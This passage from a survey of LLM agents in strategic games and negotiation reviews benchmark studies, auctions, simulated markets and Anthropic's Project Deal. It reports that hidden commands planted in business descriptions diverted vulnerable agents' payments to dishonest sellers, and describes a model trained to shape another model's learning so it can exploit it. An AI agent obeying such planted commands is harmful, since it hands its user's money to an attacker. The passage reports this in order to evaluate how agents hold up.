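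Other researchers have compared models' results in games with their scores on general benchmarks. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports that models with higher scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding usually did better in a buying-and-selling game. However, GPT-4-turbo scored well on those tests and won only about 8% of its games as the seller. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) reports that scores in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, rose with scores in mathematics and coding. That comparison covered only eight models, so a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Neither comparison involved working for a real client.

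A game score can't predict anything if it doesn't record what the model chose. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked 1,855 of their own games and found that some models had used up a 1,024-token limit and returned nothing, and the software had filled in a fixed action each time. In a word-matching game, 35.7% of the recorded moves came from such errors. They withdrew their profile of the model Kimi K2 and also corrected the equilibrium rate of bluffing with a low number from 34% to two-thirds. They don't claim that their results carry over to ordinary social interaction.

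### From a fixed opponent to one that adapts

Strong models can exploit a fixed opponent, as the rock-paper-scissors experiments showed. *GENSTRAT* also tested models against programs in five solved games, scoring the worst possible response 0 and the best 1. When the prompt described the program's strategy, GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.01 (values just above 1 are within the margin of error). Without that description, they scored 0.81 and 0.71.

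An opponent may also study the model. Where equilibrium play calls for mixing, GPT-6 Astra usually gave the same answer every time. The researchers estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from this, provided Astra's other moves followed the equilibrium. That estimate applies to games small enough to solve. Researchers still haven't measured how much a frontier model could lose in full-size poker to an opponent who studies it.

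A harder case is an opponent that changes what the model learns. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, to play repeated matrix games against each other. One copy was an ordinary learner, so after every 20 rounds, training adjusted its weights to favour the choices that had earned more, as if the other player would never change.

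The other copy, the shaper, saw the latest moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred. Training adjusted it only after five sets of 20 rounds, using its total points from all five. It could therefore learn to give up points early if that taught the other player a habit it could exploit later. The table gives average points per round after training.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
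|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper reduced its cooperation, held it steady for a while so that the learner kept cooperating, and then reduced it again. By the end, the shaper almost always defected while the learner almost always cooperated. In matching pennies, the learner would have broken even by playing randomly, so it must have become almost completely predictable.

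Shaping can also help both players. In the Stag Hunt, 90% of pairs of ordinary learners settled on the outcome that was worse for both, while every pair with a shaper reached the better one. When the researchers rewarded the shaper most for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it taught its partner to cooperate, and the partner earned 2.86 points per round instead of 1.

The shaper also succeeded both against learners that started out more cooperative and against those that started out less so. An ordinary learner given a summary of past moves didn't achieve the same effect, so the advantage came from how the shaper was trained and not just from having the summary.

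This would be much harder to do to a typical commercial model, because its weights don't change after each conversation. The shaper also trained against the same learner it later exploited, and each player's move was a single token. The experiment is more relevant to a company that keeps retraining its agent on past negotiations. A supplier who deals with that agent often enough could influence what it learns. Nobody has shown this with a large model or in a real negotiation.

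### Free chat and structured offers

The rules of a board game limit what each player can do, but agents who negotiate in ordinary language can misread an offer or disagree about whether they have a deal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether stricter rules help. Two copies of a model divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. One agent valued a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. If each agent takes all of its preferred good, the total value is 400, the maximum. Splitting both goods evenly gives 300, or 75% of the maximum.

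The agents either chatted freely or sent offers in a fixed format. In a third setup, which also used the fixed format, a program checked each message and returned any that broke the rules. Each figure in the table is the average share of the maximum value across 30 negotiations, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

| Model | Free chat | Fixed format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
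| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.8% | 75.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.1% | 83.5% | 82.8% |

All the negotiations in the fixed format ended in agreement, compared with 90% of Llama 3.1's free chats and 93% of Scout's. Part of this difference comes from software error, since Albayaydh and Zhao read Llama 3.1's three failed chats and found that two had ended in a deal the software missed.

Reaching agreement also showed little about how well the models negotiated. With the fixed format alone, Llama 3.1 did about as well as an even split, which needs no negotiation. Scout did better, but captured only about a third of the extra value available beyond an even split. The checks made Llama 3.1's results more consistent but made no clear difference to Scout's.

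In a second experiment, three agents bid for an item in an auction where the winner paid the second-highest bid, so each agent's best bid was the item's full value to it. Scout, which valued the item at 90, bid 90 in all 30 trials. Llama 3.1 did so once, and its other bids ranged from 75 to 100. The agent with the highest value still won every time, because the next-highest value was 65, so a company that checked only who won would not have noticed the difference between the two models. Against a rival who bid 95, however, a bid of 100 would have won the item at a loss of 5.

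Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to divide five jobs, and only 1 of 24 attempts succeeded. All the agents in that task had the same strict format, so the failure doesn't show that free chat is worse.

### Hidden demand and hidden costs

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with larger models. A seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and a buyer resells it at 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two have up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment.

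Suppose demand averages 40, with a standard deviation of 10. The most profitable order is 40 units, which cost 1,200 to make. Demand will sometimes fall below 40, so the buyer expects to sell about 36 units, for about 2,160. Any payment between 1,200 and 2,160 lets both sides expect a profit. If the buyer's agent agrees to pay 2,300, it has accepted a contract that the buyer should refuse.

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time, and their contracts captured 95.4% of the available value. Older baseline models such as GPT-4o mini accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and 0.0% for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

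Negotiations took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. At the discount rates in the prompts, the agents' deals were worth about a third less than the best possible outcome, mostly because of this delay. But two LLMs can exchange offers in seconds, so the loss from delay in real use depends more on how long people take to approve each step.

Stronger models created more value but didn't reliably keep more of it. When copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller against the other two companies' flagship models. In *GENSTRAT*, however, the ranking predicted a model's own earnings better than it predicted the joint gain. The contracts and models differed, so neither pattern will necessarily hold in a new negotiation. Conversation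 also affected the split. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share in negotiations between copies of GPT-5 mini rose from 42% to 51%.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had agents haggle over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The seller's agent knew an estimate of the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its budget. Some buyers exceeded their budget or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers sold below cost. Buyers with bigger budgets also accepted smaller discounts, although they were always instructed to seek the lowest price.

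OpenAI's o3 negotiated the best prices overall, but it closed relatively few deals as a seller, and GPT-4.1 made more total profit. The models in this experiment are now old, but the result shows a problem with judging an agent by price alone.

### Many rivals at once

In a market, an agent can bargain well and still lose the sale. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra et al., 2026) simulates a freight market where every shipper negotiates with every carrier at the same time. A matching procedure then decides which deals go ahead, and shippers prefer the cheapest carrier. Suppose the usual price on a route is $2,000, and two carriers agree prices of $2,100 and $2,050 with the only shipper. The second carrier gets the job even though the first bargained better.

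One non-LLM program had trained only on separate one-to-one negotiations. When shippers became scarce, it won a job in only 16% of negotiations, down from 62%. With nine carriers for seven shippers, the average carrier could have won up to 78% of the time. Testing the program against one opponent at a time would not have revealed this weakness.

Nine open LLMs with up to 72 billion parameters also competed in the market. They did significantly worse than the two strongest specialised programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and significantly better in none. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 won a job only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding a 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU computer. Faster hardware might have improved its result even if it bargained the same way.

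Microsoft's simulated market adds search and dishonest sellers. In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), *Magentic Marketplace*, agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among as many as 300 businesses, asked about prices and services, and paid for an order. The customer's gain was

$$U = V \times F - P,$$

where $V$ is the value of a suitable order, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. If a suitable meal is worth $40 and costs $20, the customer gains $20. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating that the customer asked for, the customer loses $20.

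When the software supplied the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customers' total gain close to the maximum. They did worse when they had to search themselves, and most models did even worse with a longer list of results. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

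The agents also tended to take the first offer. Depending on the model and market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and they rarely chose the third. Customers lose nothing by this when the later offers are no better, so these rates alone don't show how much customers lost. But the tendency gives businesses a strong reason to reply quickly, even if that means a worse price or lower quality. The order of the search results had much less effect on the leading models.

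Bansal and colleagues tested manipulation by having some businesses add fake awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden commands to their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable, and the hidden commands often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. Chess and poker scores don't measure this weakness, because opponents in those games can't add written instructions to the game state.

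### Trading for real people

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic tested agents with real goods. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then traded for them without asking for approval. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000.

In parallel versions, the company randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, and the median price was $12. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance.

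The result fits the idea that a generally stronger model bargains better, but it comes from only two models made by one company. The participants were also colleagues with little reason to cheat each other. One participant had told their agent that seeming nice mattered more than haggling.

Anthropic found that instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices after it controlled for sellers' asking prices. Prompts mattered more in a competition where people wrote and refined instructions for their agents, which then held about 120,000 negotiations. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that warmth, dominance and planning all affected the results.

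### What games leave out

Real trades rarely have the known right answers that make games useful as tests. In the solved betting games, researchers could calculate that GPT-6 Astra chose a best action 99% of the time. In Project Deal, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65 and Haiku sold it for $38, but nobody knows the most the buyer would have paid. Games also let researchers isolate a skill such as mixing and repeat the test thousands of times.

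Most games leave out the protections people have in ordinary business. A company can decline to deal, while a player usually has to make a move. A contract can penalize a broken promise, and a supplier that cheats one customer may lose others. A person can also review the agent's decision. An agent that plays a game badly might therefore do little harm where these protections exist.

A human reviewer can see that a purchase exceeds the budget, but is unlikely to notice that a better agent would have saved $3. Game scores also don't measure whether an agent understands what its user wants. In Project Deal, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one the user already owned. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents assist people with high-stakes transactions and gain more independence as they prove reliable.

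### Low-stakes and high-stakes uses

The table suggests what each kind of evidence could reasonably support when an agent sells used household goods and when it negotiates a large supply contract.

| Evidence | Household goods | Large supply contract |
|---|---|---|
| High score in one game | A trial with a small budget | Further testing |
| High rank across many new games | Choosing the model over a much weaker one | Ruling out weak models before further testing |
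| Small losses to an opponent trained to exploit it | More evidence than this use needs | Use in the same game, with the same prompts and tools |
| Good results in a simulated market with rivals and dishonest sellers | Acting alone with a spending limit | Drafting offers for a person to approve |
| Good results with real people and goods | Acting alone in a similar market | Little, unless the contracts and incentives are similar |

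For the supply contract, the company would also have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the model or the prompt, since a new description can change how a model plays. If the company can state the problem precisely, a solver or another specialised program may negotiate better.

Each tier of models took part in 720 negotiations in Liang and Xu's main experiment. Even if a model accepts no loss-making contract in 720 negotiations, its true rate of accepting them could be as high as about 0.4%. Liang and Xu recommend that a program check the profit on every contract a weaker model accepts. The check is simple arithmetic, so it makes sense for stronger models too when one bad contract could cost millions.
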